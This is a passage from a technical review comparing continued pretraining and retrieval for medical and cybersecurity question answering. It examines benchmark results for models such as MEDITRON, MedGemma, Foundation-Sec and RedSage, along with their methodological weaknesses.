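It is a coincidence that adaptation adds the same average gain with and without retrieval. On the two literature datasets, retrieval cuts the average gain from adaptation by about half, from 9.2 points to 4.5. On the three exam datasets, it raises the gain from 5.2 points to 8.4. These changes cancel out only because the average gives 500 PubMedQA* questions the same weight as 4,183 MedMCQA questions. If every question counted equally, adaptation would add 5.3 points closed-book and 8.2 with retrieval,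 and the methods would look like complements. Because the result depends on the mix of questions, the average is a poor guide to any particular kind of expertise.

Training and retrieval overlap on literature questions because both draw on PubMed, so a model that can read a finding gains little from having memorised it. Hernández Cano and colleagues trained MEDITRON on 48.1 billion tokens, including 16.1 million abstracts and 5 million full papers, and the questions come from similar abstracts. Even in a search of the full combined collection, the abstract behind a PubMedQA* question ranked first 79.6% of the time.

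Some of the closed-book gain on PubMedQA* may not come from memorised knowledge. GPT-4 easily beat MEDITRON on the other four datasets but scored only 39.6% on this one, against MEDITRON's 53.4%. The models may differ in how often they answer "maybe", which would matter less with the abstract in the prompt.

Exam questions are harder to look up because a typical MedQA-US question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step in treatment, which a single passage is unlikely to settle. Xiong and colleagues suggest that helpful passages for such questions are difficult to find. Retrieval lowered Llama 2's score by almost three points on both MMLU-Med and MedQA-US. Because the search tool supplied so little of what the exams required, it could not replace what the model had gained from training, and that gain did not shrink when retrieval was added.

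That accounts for a steady gain but not a growing one. The growth is clear only on MedMCQA, where retrieval added 5.9 points to MEDITRON's score and 0.5 to Llama 2's. The difference between those gains is about 3.5 standard errors if the four scores are independent, so it is very unlikely to be chance. On the other two exam datasets, the growth is at most about one standard error. Medical training may have helped MEDITRON pick out the useful passages, which would make the two methods complementary on those questions, but the models also differed in ways unrelated to medicine. The fall on the two literature datasets combined is about 1.7 standard errors, so it is plausible but not firmly established.

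### Whether continued pretraining produced the gain

Hernández Cano and colleagues also trained versions of MEDITRON on each exam's own training questions, but Xiong and colleagues tested the publicly released version, which had only the continued pretraining. The 6.80 points therefore don't include any benefit from training on exam questions. Xiong and colleagues confusingly describe the comparison as showing the effect of supervised fine-tuning, a term that usually means training on questions with answers.

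MIRAGE does not compare MEDITRON with its true base model. Hernández Cano and colleagues started from the raw version of Llama 2, which had no instruction training, whereas Xiong and colleagues tested the chat version, which did. The two models in MIRAGE therefore differ in chat training as well as medical training. Because raw models follow instructions poorly, Xiong and colleagues also gave MEDITRON, but not Llama 2, a mock example with placeholders that showed the expected form of an answer.

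*MEDITRON-70B* contains a closer comparison. Hernández Cano and colleagues tested Llama 2 against MEDITRON before and after training both models on the same practice exam questions. The scores are percentages averaged over five tests.

| Condition | Llama 2 70B | MEDITRON-70B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw models, five worked examples in the prompt | 60.8 | 63.3 | 2.5 |
| After exam practice | 67.2 | 69.0 | 1.8 |
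| After exam practice, reasoning step by step | 68.7 | 69.7 | 1.0 |
| After exam practice, majority vote of five reasoned answers | 69.2 | 72.0 | 2.8 |

Continued pretraining adds between 1.0 and 2.8 points here, far less than the 6.80 in MIRAGE. The gap is widest on exams. The raw models differed by an average of only 0.8 points on the three tests most like MIRAGE's exam datasets, compared with the 5.2 that Xiong and colleagues found on those datasets. On the same 1,273 licensing questions, raw Llama 2 scored 58.4% with worked examples, and the chat version scored 47.8% without them. MIRAGE's set-up evidently suited Llama 2 badly, which probably explains much of MEDITRON's apparent advantage on exams.

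One of the five tests, PubMedQA, also provides evidence about retrieval. Hernández Cano and colleagues used it in its original form, with the relevant abstract in the prompt, which is equivalent to having a search tool that always finds the right page. Before fine-tuning, MEDITRON scored 79.8% and Llama 2 scored 72.8%, a gap of 7.0 points. But Llama 2's score varied by about seven points depending on which worked examples it was given, so the question format probably explains part of its lower score. After both models were fine-tuned on questions of this type, the gap fell to 2.0 points, or ten questions out of 500, and it was 1.2 and 1.6 points under the two step-by-step conditions. Differences that small could be chance, and they are close to the gain in the EntiGraph experiment.

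### Too many passages for the prompt

The retrieval scores have a separate weakness. Thirty-two passages averaging 221 tokens come to 7,072 tokens, but Llama 2 and MEDITRON could each process only 4,096 at a time. At most 18 average passages would fit, even without the question, instructions or answer. Some of the retrieved text must have been missing from the prompt, and Xiong and colleagues do not explain how the system selected what to drop.

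The limit was the same for both models, so it doesn't obviously favour either, but it does make retrieval look weaker than it was, probably more so on exams. Xiong and colleagues varied the number of passages given to GPT-3.5, which could take in 16,384 tokens. With eight or fewer passages, its exam scores tended to be worse than with no retrieval, and they improved as the number rose to 32. On PubMedQA*, a single passage was enough for high accuracy. Cutting prompts short would therefore lower scores most on exam questions, where training seems most valuable.

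The gains of the six models are what one would expect if the longer prompts had been cut. The three that could process at least 16,384 tokens gained between 6.5 and 10.9 points from retrieval. Llama 2 and MEDITRON each gained 3.1. PMC-LLaMA, a smaller medical model limited to 2,048 tokens, gained 0.5. The models differ in other respects too, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

Mixtral, a newer general open-weight model, did not have this problem. It averaged 61.42% closed-book and 69.48% with retrieval. With retrieval, it beat MEDITRON with retrieval on all five datasets, by an average of 9.3 points. Its closed-book average was also 1.2 points higher than MEDITRON's average with retrieval. In early 2024, someone who wanted the most accurate medical model would have done better to download Mixtral than to train Llama 2 on 48 billion tokens. Medical training might also have improved Mixtral,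 but the study did not test this.

### One source of knowledge, two kinds of model

MIRAGE also doesn't meet the requirement that both methods use the same text. MEDITRON's training text included full papers and clinical guidelines, while the search collection had textbooks and Wikipedia instead. Klila, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, removed that difference by taking everything from the United States government's Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which merges more than 200 biomedical vocabularies and records how their terms are related.

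Klila and colleagues turned UMLS into a knowledge graph, a network of 3.4 million concepts joined by 34.2 million labelled links. For training, they wrote out the links and definitions as about 100 million words of text and used it to continue pretraining two older models, the general language model BERT and BioBERT, a version of BERT already trained on biomedical papers. For retrieval, they connected the graph itself to Llama 3 8B. The system searches for concepts similar to the question, follows their links to neighbouring concepts, and adds the resulting part of the graph to the prompt as short statements.

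| Model | Method | PubMedQA before | PubMedQA after | BioASQ before | BioASQ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Continued pretraining | 50.7 | 53.0 | 66.6 | 71.6 |
| BioBERT | Continued pretraining | 52.8 | 54.2 | 79.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Graph retrieval | 51.2 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

The retrieval system has the highest final score on both tests, and Klila and colleagues take this as evidence that retrieval is competitive with training or better. On BioASQ, however, Llama 3 started 8.4 points ahead of BERT, and both models then improved by 5.0 points, or seven more correct answers each out of 140 questions.

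The results don't allow a direct comparison of retrieval and training because the two methods started from different models. BERT and BioBERT learn by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one, and they had to be fine-tuned on each test's training questions first. Llama 3 is far more capable, writes its answers, and had no such fine-tuning. If retrieval had helped Llama 3 more than training helped BERT, the reason could have been the method or the model. Klila and colleagues also never gave a trained model access to the graph, so they did not measure what training adds to retrieval.

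Its most useful result is that the same training text raised BERT's BioASQ score by five points but lowered BioBERT's by four. Klila and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns, since BioBERT had already been trained on billions of words of biomedical text and the new material was tiny by comparison. Today's open models have been trained on far more of the literature than BERT was, so BioBERT is probably the closer analogy.

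The paper's worked example shows why retrieval scores should not be read too literally: on yes-or-no questions, a model can gain accuracy from text that merely suggests a connection. Asked whether the drug ibudilast is effective for multiple sclerosis, Llama 3 first answered no. The system then retrieved a chain of links connecting ibudilast to multiple sclerosis through a terminology used for clinical trials, and the model changed its answer to yes, as expected. But the chain records only that the two terms appear in the same vocabulary, which is not evidence that the drug works.

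### A newer comparison, and what is still missing

One recent study tests all four combinations, with and without medical training and with and without retrieval. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compares Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small general model, with MedGemma 4B, its medical version. Both have instruction training, so they are better matched in that respect than the pair in MIRAGE. Each model answered the 1,273 licensing questions three times under each condition, and the majority answer counted. The scores are in per cent.

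| Model | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3 | 51.4 |

MedGemma's lead falls from 6.8 points closed-book to 4.1 points with retrieval. The remaining lead amounts to 52 questions and is unlikely to be chance. The fall could easily be noise, because retrieval made no significant difference to either model. If the fall is real, it suggests that retrieval and continued pretraining are partial substitutes.

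The retrieval was also fairly weak, supplying three passages from a collection of explanations for MedMCQA exam questions. Buskila acknowledges that the collection was not authoritative and that better text or a better search program could change the result. Both models were small and ran in a compressed form that can lower accuracy by a few points. All of this would tend to make training look better against retrieval than it should.

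A more basic problem is that MedGemma's advantage on text questions does not come from continued pretraining on medical literature. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google added medical images with their captions or reports during pretraining, but no further standalone medical text. MedGemma later learned from a larger model's answers to exam questions, including 9,275 from MedQA, the dataset Buskila used for testing, and 182,806 from MedMCQA. The test questions were separate from the practice questions but of the same kind. Buskila's 4.1 points therefore measure the effect of exam practice and of learning from a stronger model. This training may also explain why retrieval did not help MedGemma, since the search collection came from the same MedMCQA questions it had practised on.

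No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested both a current large open-weight model and its base model, each with and without retrieval, where the two differ only by continued pretraining. Several come close. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tests nine models with and without retrieval, including the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma, but not the Gemma model it came from. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) pairs Gemma 3 with a medical model from the Llama family, so neither is the other's base. *ADEPT* (2025) proposes a method of continued pretraining and tests it on medicine, but does not cover retrieval.

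Both methods may also add less to newer models on questions like these. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) found that retrieval usually changed the scores of five general open models by only one or two points, and Kim and colleagues found that its benefit shrank as models improved. There are signs of the same limit for training in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model made from Gemma 4 31B, which was released long after the models in the four-way tests. Its developers report clear improvements in medical conversation, but on multiple-choice questions they claim only that no score fell more than marginally below the base model's.

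## Medical studies that tested one method at a time

Most medical studies test either continued pretraining or retrieval, not both. They can't show what training adds for someone who already has a search tool, but they cover many more models than the four-way tests do. Two large studies found little benefit, one from training and the other from retrieval. Both results depend heavily on how the researchers ran the comparison.

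### Medical models against their own base models

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they came from. Four were trained mainly on PubMed papers. Clinical-Camel-70B was trained on a mix of papers, chat transcripts and exam questions, and the developers of the two OpenBioLLM models did not disclose their training text. All the models answered 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, without a search tool.

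With three worked examples in the prompt, the adapted models were significantly better than their base models in 12.1% of cases, statistically tied in 49.8% and significantly worse in 38.2%. These percentages are averages of the seven models' rates, and the total counts were 11 wins, 44 ties and 34 losses. The totals are a poor guide to any one model because BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-70B had ten of the wins, while MEDITRON-7B and BioMedGPT-LM-7B had 22 of the losses. MEDITRON-70B, which led Llama 2 by 6.8 points in MIRAGE, had no wins, nine ties and four losses.

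Developers had reported gains for several of these models. Jeong and colleagues found two reasons why such gains disappear in a stricter test, the larger being the prompt. For each model and question set, they tried 11 prompt formats with 10 sets of worked examples and kept the combination that did best on separate practice questions. Small differences mattered. For example, on one question set, the best format for Clinical-Camel differed from the best for its base model, Llama 2 70B, mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

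When both models received the prompt that worked best for Clinical-Camel, Clinical-Camel significantly beat Llama 2 on 54.5% of the question sets and lost on none. When each model had its own best prompt, Clinical-Camel won on none and lost on 36.4%. A developer who refines a prompt while building a medical model, then tests the base model with the same prompt, can therefore report a gain that comes mostly from the prompt rather than the medical training.

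The other reason is chance. On a 135-question anatomy test, one answer moves the score by 0.7 points, so two equally good models will rarely get identical scores. Jeong and colleagues estimated this noise by bootstrapping. They drew a new test of the same size at random from the original questions, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference between the two models' scores. They did this 10,000 times and counted a win only if the middle 95% of the differences lay above zero.

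Without worked examples, the adapted models won 9.4% of cases under these rules. When Jeong and colleagues instead gave both models the adapted model's best prompt and counted every difference as a win or a loss, the figure rose to 70.5%.

The many ties may have occurred because much of the extra training repeated text that the base models had already been trained on. Most of the adapted models were trained on PubMed, and the open collections that developers use for general pretraining often include it.

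### How further training can damage a model

Repetition could explain why training added little, but not why the adapted models did worse in more than a third of cases. They did worse partly because they had trouble stating an answer. In the main test, each model wrote a reply and a program looked for the chosen option. A reply that repeated the whole list or named two options counted as wrong. Jeong and colleagues also ran a version in which the program compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. In that version, losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, while wins stayed near 11%.

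Next-word training on papers rewards a model for continuing papers. It doesn't reinforce answering in a requested format, and the parameter changes can make the model less likely to do so. Someone who retrained a model for its knowledge could work around badly formatted replies, so the results where the model is forced to answer with a letter are more useful for assessing risk. Those results show about as many wins as losses, and ties in three quarters of cases.

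Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, saw the same damage in three newer instruction-tuned models after continuing their pretraining on German medical web pages. Average scores on four German medical tests rose by 6.6 points for Mistral 7B, 5.8 for Qwen2.5 7B and 1.6 for the stronger Mistral Small 24B, but the models lost some of their ability to follow instructions. Blending the trained parameters with the original ones restored part of that ability, though the blended models were wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

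The gains for the two small models are larger than most of the gains Jeong and colleagues found, perhaps because general pretraining includes less medical text in German than in English. The gain for the 24-billion-parameter model is about as large as the standard error of its score, so it could be due to chance. Without additional medical training, that model scored 71.9%, well above the medically trained versions of Mistral 7B (56.3%) and Qwen2.5 7B (64.9%).

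For someone with a search tool, it matters more whether training damages a model's ability to use text in its prompt. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the audit, offers some indirect evidence. It adds three more medical models and questions about hospital notes, which are open-book because the prompt includes the note or an extract from it. The table shows how often the adapted model did significantly better or worse than its base model. "After practice" means both models had first trained on questions of the same kind.

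| Test | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, three worked examples | 11 | 44 | 34 |
| Medical knowledge, answer forced to a letter | 10 | 66 | 13 |
| Clinical notes, three worked examples | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| Clinical notes, answer forced to a letter | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Medical knowledge, after practice | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, after practice | 5 | 68 | 2 |

When given worked examples, the adapted models won 26.7% of the comparisons on clinical notes and lost 56.7%. This suggests that training on papers did not make them better at reading medical text in general, but the result rests on only 30 comparisons across three sets of questions. Two sets test the meaning of abbreviations and the third tests whether one statement follows from another, and these tasks are quite different from finding an answer in a research paper.

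Practice removed nearly all the losses. It also revealed a small benefit on medical knowledge, averaging 1.6 points, close to the 1.8 that Hernández Cano and colleagues found for MEDITRON after exam practice. The adapted models made from Llama 3 tended to win less often than those made from the older Llama 2.

### Newer medical models

Recent medical models have done better against their base models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi et al., 2026) tested 61 models on 19 sets of medical tasks with checkable answers and ranked them by mean win rate, which measures how often each model beats the others. MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, against 0.461 for Gemma 3 27B. AntAngelMed scored 0.552, against 0.517 for its base model, Ling Flash 2.0, although another table in the paper puts them almost level, at 0.489 and 0.487. Baichuan-M3 scored 0.598, slightly below the 0.603 of its base model, Qwen3 235B, but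 it beat Qwen3 by 0.568 to 0.516 on open-ended tasks graded by other language models.

Warner and colleagues chose a prompt for each set of tasks rather than for each model, so some of these differences could be the prompt effects that Jeong and colleagues described. The comparisons also don't isolate continued pretraining. Google added no standalone medical text when it pretrained MedGemma, and the apparent gain of Baichuan-M2, which was trained to reason at length, comes from comparing it with a base model that was not. Some kinds of medical training evidently still improve recent models, but these results are weak evidence that next-word training on the literature is one of them.

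### Retrieval on five open models

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested retrieval in roughly the way Jeong and colleagues had tested training. They tested five general open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions, five written for experts and five for the public. Each model answered without retrieval and then with the top five documents from each of four search methods. The documents came from four collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers, and patients' exchanges with doctors on HealthCareMagic.

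Their overall finding of a one- or two-point change fits the seven sets of open-ended questions better than the three multiple-choice sets. The table below gives the average accuracy on the multiple-choice sets in per cent, and its last column gives the range across the four collections.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7 | 68.6–72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3 | 79.7–81.4 |
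| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 77.3–80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4 | 82.3–86.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6 | 84.0–84.9 |

Retrieval lowered the average score in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and collection, and by more than two points in 12 of them. If these results are taken at face value, searching the medical literature makes small models noticeably worse at medical exams.

However, the scores without retrieval are suspiciously high. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 80.8% on MedMCQA. The average across all models in *Medmarks* was 65.6% on the same test. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of repeated search, measured 59.3% for Qwen3-8B, a newer model of the same size, and cites 73.7% for a version of GPT-4 with five worked examples.

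Worked examples might explain part of this, but the evidence is contradictory. The prompts that Nourbakhsh and colleagues print contain none, and they describe the test without retrieval as giving the model only the question. Yet in a separate experiment, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.89% with one worked example, almost exactly its 82.8% average without retrieval. They do not explain the match. One example mostly shows a model what form an answer should take, so it seems unlikely to add 20 points unless it closely resembled the test question.

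In the same experiment, the small models' scores were fragile. With ten worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell to 10.06%, far below chance, presumably because the long prompt stopped it from giving usable answers.

Some retrieval scores are also odd. On the licensing questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.1% without retrieval, 81.1% with medical textbooks and 91.7% with Yahoo Answers. The 10.6-point gap between Yahoo Answers and the textbooks probably has little to do with their medical content.

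If the test without retrieval included a worked example and the tests with retrieval did not, the missing example could explain the losses. If something else inflated all the scores, retrieval had less room to help than it would with a model that truly scores 60%. In either case, the multiple-choice results are weak evidence that retrieval lowers accuracy and give no usable estimate of how much it could help.

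The open-ended results avoid that problem, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored them mainly with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. A correct answer in different words scores badly, so a small change in score could hide a larger change in accuracy. The five models averaged about 13 or 14 out of 100 without retrieval, and the best search collection raised a model's average by at most 1.18 points. The main exception was BioASQ, whose questions come from PubMed literature. Searching PubMed raised Llama 3.1 70B's score there from 21.93 to 28.98, though on only 80 questions.

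### What a second search adds

Chen and colleagues report a larger benefit. Their agentic search system raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general open-weight model that can read images, from 72.8% to 78.6%. The system searches about 350,000 pages from biomedical papers, and a second language model picks out the most relevant ones. The main model reads these pages and either answers or writes a new query, for up to three rounds.

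Chen and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time. Scores are in per cent.

| Version | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MMLU-Med | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 71.4 | 62.4 | 73.7 | 83.7 | 72.8 |
| One search, text passages | 74.8 | 66.2 | 73.3 | 86.2 | 75.1 |
| One search, page images | 75.8 | 67.0 | 74.9 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Up to three searches | 77.6 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 88.4 | 77.6 |
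| Notes kept between searches | 79.4 | 69.2 | 77.2 | 88.6 | 78.6 |

Of the 5.8 points, 2.3 come from a single search of ordinary text, close to the one or two points that Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe. Repeating the search adds 1.5, and letting the model keep notes between rounds adds another 1.0. The remaining 1.0 comes from showing the model pictures of whole pages, which preserve tables and layout that text extraction can scramble. All the scores come from a single run without confidence intervals, and Chen and colleagues call the smaller gains suggestive.

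The model answered 61.4% of questions after one search. On MedQA, a second round corrected about 7.6% of the errors that remained after the first, and a third round about 2.5%. More rounds would probably add little, at least with this search tool and this kind of question. Other work on repeated search in medicine includes *From Conflict to Consensus* (2026), which mainly uses Qwen3-8B.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model had to say which side effect to monitor in a patient starting hydroxychloroquine, a drug for lupus. The first search returned pages on uses and dosing. In the second round, the model searched for screening guidelines on retinal toxicity, found a monitoring schedule and gave retinal toxicity as its answer. But the second query already contained the answer, so the model must have had some information about it before that search. Medical training could in principle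 help a model write such a query, but Chen and colleagues did not test an adapted model.

### Why retrieval helps in some tests and not in others

Retrieval can correct a wrong answer only if the search finds a passage containing the right one and the model then uses it. It can also mislead a model that would have been right without it. The net gain is therefore

Gain = (1 − k) × f × u − k × h.

Here k is the share of questions the model answers correctly without help. For the rest, f is the chance that the search puts the answer in the prompt, and u is the chance that the model then uses it. The last term is the harm, where h is the chance that retrieved text turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

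The gain from retrieval depends heavily on k, the share of questions the model already gets right. As a hypothetical example, suppose the search finds the answer 70% of the time, the model uses that answer half the time, and retrieved text spoils 5% of the answers that would have been correct. Retrieval then adds one percentage point for a model that already gets 85% of the questions right, and 17 points for a model that gets 45% right.

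Chen and colleagues' PubMedQA results fit this account. The model scored 73.7% before any search, whereas GPT-4 scored only 39.6% in MIRAGE without the relevant abstracts. The higher score suggests that Chen and colleagues left the abstract in the prompt. They also removed the test questions' source articles from the search collection. A first search could then add little to what was already in the prompt, and the score fell by only 0.4 points.

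They also examined why the full system got some MedQA questions wrong. In 55.6% of these cases, no relevant page reached the model because the search or the filtering step missed it. In 29.5%, the model had a relevant page but misinterpreted it. In the other 14.9%, a new query was off topic. One person sorted the errors, so the percentages are approximate, but they suggest that a better search tool and a model that interprets pages more accurately would both help.

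The clearest evidence about the reader comes from a smaller experiment by Nourbakhsh and colleagues. They took 100 PubMedQA questions for which a language model judged that every search method had found enough information to answer. Models scored between 38% and 46% without retrieval, which is normal for this test without the abstracts, so the puzzle about their other baselines doesn't arise here. With passages found by keyword search, Llama 3.1 70B improved from 41% to 66%, while Qwen2.5 72B fell from 38% to 35% with the same passages. On 100 questions, chance could easily explain Qwen's three-point drop but not Llama's 25-point gain. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, all five models did worse than they had with no retrieval.

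Weak retrieval results do not show that training is the better way to add knowledge, because training has the same limits. It can correct only the answers that the base model gets wrong, and it can spoil answers that were right. As the base model answers more questions correctly, both methods have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. In Doll and colleagues' study, the benefit of training shrank from 6.6 to 5.8 to 1.6 points as the base model's score rose from 49.7% to 59.1% to 71.9%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially since the highest-scoring one was also much larger, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern for retrieval.

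A test of what continued pretraining adds should therefore use questions that the base model gets wrong and the literature answers. Some existing questions leave plenty of room for improvement. The models in *Medmarks* averaged about 24% on MedXpertQA, its hardest checkable test.

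## Security question answering with adapted models and with retrieval

Public records answer many computer security questions that base models get wrong. People disclose new software vulnerabilities every day, and public databases publish a short entry on each. Since 2025, developers have released several open models adapted to security, but have tested them almost entirely closed-book. Researchers studying retrieval have mostly used general models, so comparing adaptation with retrieval requires combining results from different papers.

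### What the questions ask

Most of the developers used CTIBench, a set of tests from 2024. CTI stands for cyber threat intelligence, which is evidence about attackers, their methods and the flaws they exploit. Three of its tests matter most here:

- The knowledge test has 2,500 multiple-choice questions. They come from security standards, data-protection law and public catalogues such as ATT&CK, which lists attackers' known methods, according to Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*.
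- The weakness-mapping test has 1,000 vulnerability reports. Each describes a flaw in a particular product, and the model has to say what kind of flaw it is, using a public catalogue called CWE.
- The severity test has another 1,000 reports and asks for a rating under CVSS, a standard scoring system. The rating depends on factors such as how complex an attack would be and what access the attacker would need first.

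Weakness mapping is difficult because there are more than 900 categories, some of them nearly identical (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *CTIConnect*). For example, writing past the end of a program's allotted memory and reading past the end are separate categories.

A good search could answer most of the knowledge questions, because the standards and catalogues are public. It could often answer the other two kinds, on weakness category and severity, because a vulnerability's public entry often lists both. When a vulnerability is too new to have been categorised, a search can supply definitions and similar past cases, but the model has to make the judgement. Garg (2025) notes in *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity* that conflicting severity scores from different organisations are normal, so a lookup may return several answers.

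Training on the same entries can teach a model the test answers. When Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) built the security models described in *MiST*, they first stripped their source material of the vulnerability entries that the weakness-mapping and severity tests are based on. A developer who skips this step may be measuring how well a model remembers the answers.

### What training adds without a search tool

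Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B by continuing to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B on 5.1 billion tokens of security text (8 billion according to a later Cisco report). They compared it with the base Llama model, using five worked examples in each prompt, so any difference between them comes from continued pretraining alone. Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *RedSage* after training Qwen3 8B on 11.8 billion tokens. They also tested a chat model trained further on conversations about security.

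The MiST models also come from Qwen3. Their first stage of training, which the developers call "mid-training", is a form of continued pretraining because it is next-word training on security text. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberPal 2.0, a version of Qwen3 given only instruction training. The table gives scores in per cent for the versions with about 8 billion parameters.

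| Model and training | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, after | Weakness mapping, before | Weakness mapping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec, continued pretraining only | 62.3 | 66.2 | 63.0 | 72.0 |
| RedSage, continued pretraining only | 68.8 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 78.4 |
| RedSage, both kinds of training | 62.8 | 70.6 | 54.0 | 76.7 |
| MiST, both kinds of training | 58.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 74.1 |
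| CyberPal 2.0, instruction training only | 63.1 | 75.2 | 63.3 | 86.0 |

Continued pretraining alone added two to four points on the knowledge questions and nine to fifteen on weakness mapping. The gain on the knowledge questions is about as large as those in the better medical comparisons. The gain on weakness mapping is much larger, and that task requires the model to recall one of hundreds of catalogue numbers.

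Averages over many tests hide this difference. RedSage's average on nine security tests rose from 80.81% to 84.56% after continued pretraining. Two of the nine tests, weakness mapping and a true-or-false test about vulnerability entries, account for 80% of that gain. Scores on the other seven rose by about one point on average. Foundation-Sec's scores on two broader security tests were flat or slightly lower, and its general knowledge score fell by 2.4 points.

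The finished RedSage chat model scores 81.30%, against 75.71% for Qwen3's own chat version, a larger lead of 5.59 points. This is the figure in the paper's summary, but it includes the effect of 266,000 training conversations and different general instruction tuning. In CyberPal 2.0, such training added 12 points on knowledge and almost 23 on weakness mapping without any continued pretraining.

The baseline scores in the chat comparisons also vary between studies. Suryanto and colleagues and the MiST team measured the chat version of Qwen3 8B at about 54% on weakness mapping, but Levi and colleagues measured 63.3% when they had it reason before answering. Some of RedSage's 23-point gain on this test may therefore come from the test conditions, as happened with several medical models.

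#### Which text did the work

Suryanto and colleagues trained one version of RedSage only on security pages filtered from the web and another only on hand-picked sources, such as security frameworks, software manuals and tutorials. The web pages raised the average score by 1.85 points. The hand-picked sources raised it by 3.64, almost as much as training on both, although they made up less than a tenth of the total text. The most useful training material was therefore a small, well-organised set of public documents, which is also the easiest kind to search.

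MiST builds on an earlier finding by Oded Ovadia, who led both this work and the 2023 comparison of training and retrieval. He had found that models learn facts better from many paraphrases. The MiST team had a language model rewrite a small collection of expert sources as paraphrases, textbook chapters, and questions with answers. Training on this text, combined with instruction training, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on 13 tests from 48.6% to 62.4%. Qwen3 did worse on nearly every test when the team instead trained it on about twice as much ordinary security text, followed by the same instruction training.

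More than a quarter of MiST's gain came from one test, in which the model reads a description of an attack and names the matching entries in the ATT&CK catalogue. The score on this test rose from 9.4% to 60.2%. Qwen3's low starting score probably reflects poor recall of the catalogue, which is freely available online, more than an inability to understand the descriptions.

#### Whether the gain is more than memory

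In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a newer Cisco model, a version of Foundation-Sec trained to reason before answering. They tested it on CTIBench's weakness-mapping questions and on 3,000 similar questions based on recent entries, mostly from 2025. If the model had mainly memorised old entries, its lead should have shrunk on the new ones.

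| Model | CTIBench weakness mapping | Recent entries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 53.1 | 47.3 |
| Foundation-Sec, chat version | 70.4 | 61.6 |
| Foundation-Sec, reasoning version | 75.3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5 | 72.8 | 70.1 |

All four models did worse on the recent entries, but the reasoning version led Llama by 23.1 points on the new questions, compared with 22.2 on the old. The chat version's lead shrank only from 17.3 to 14.3 points. Training evidently taught the models something about classifying flaws that looking up old entries would not directly supply. Much of this may have come from instruction training, since over a quarter of the reasoning version's two million practice examples concerned security.

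On the knowledge test, Cisco's reasoning model scored 69.1%, about the same as Llama 3.3 70B (69.2%), a general model about nine times its size. The smaller size helps anyone who has to run a model on modest hardware, but it matters less to someone who can download any open model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 71.4% on the same test without special training in security. On four broader tests of security knowledge, the ordinary Qwen3 8B beat Cisco's reasoning model by between 4 and 11 points. On those tests, as with Mixtral and MEDITRON in medicine, starting from a better general model helped more than adapting an older one.

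### What retrieval adds to a general model

*Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Borah, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested retrieval with Llama 3 8B on 466 true-or-false statements about vulnerabilities, focusing on entries from 2024, and 103 multiple-choice questions about kinds of weakness. Two members of the group that created CTIBench worked on the paper. The scores are percentages.

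| Condition | Statements about vulnerabilities | Questions about weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 59.2 | 85.4 |
| Embedding search | 57.6 | 86.4 |
| Embedding and keyword search | 62.5 | 92.2 |
| Both, with matching of vulnerability numbers | 72.7 | not tested |
| Correct entry supplied | 82.8 | not tested |

Without retrieval, the model answered "false" to every statement about a vulnerability. Its score of 59.2% was therefore the share of statements that were false, and the model showed no knowledge of these vulnerabilities. Supplying the correct entry raised the score by 23.6 points. Automatic search produced more than half of that gain, but only after Borah and colleagues adapted the search to the field.

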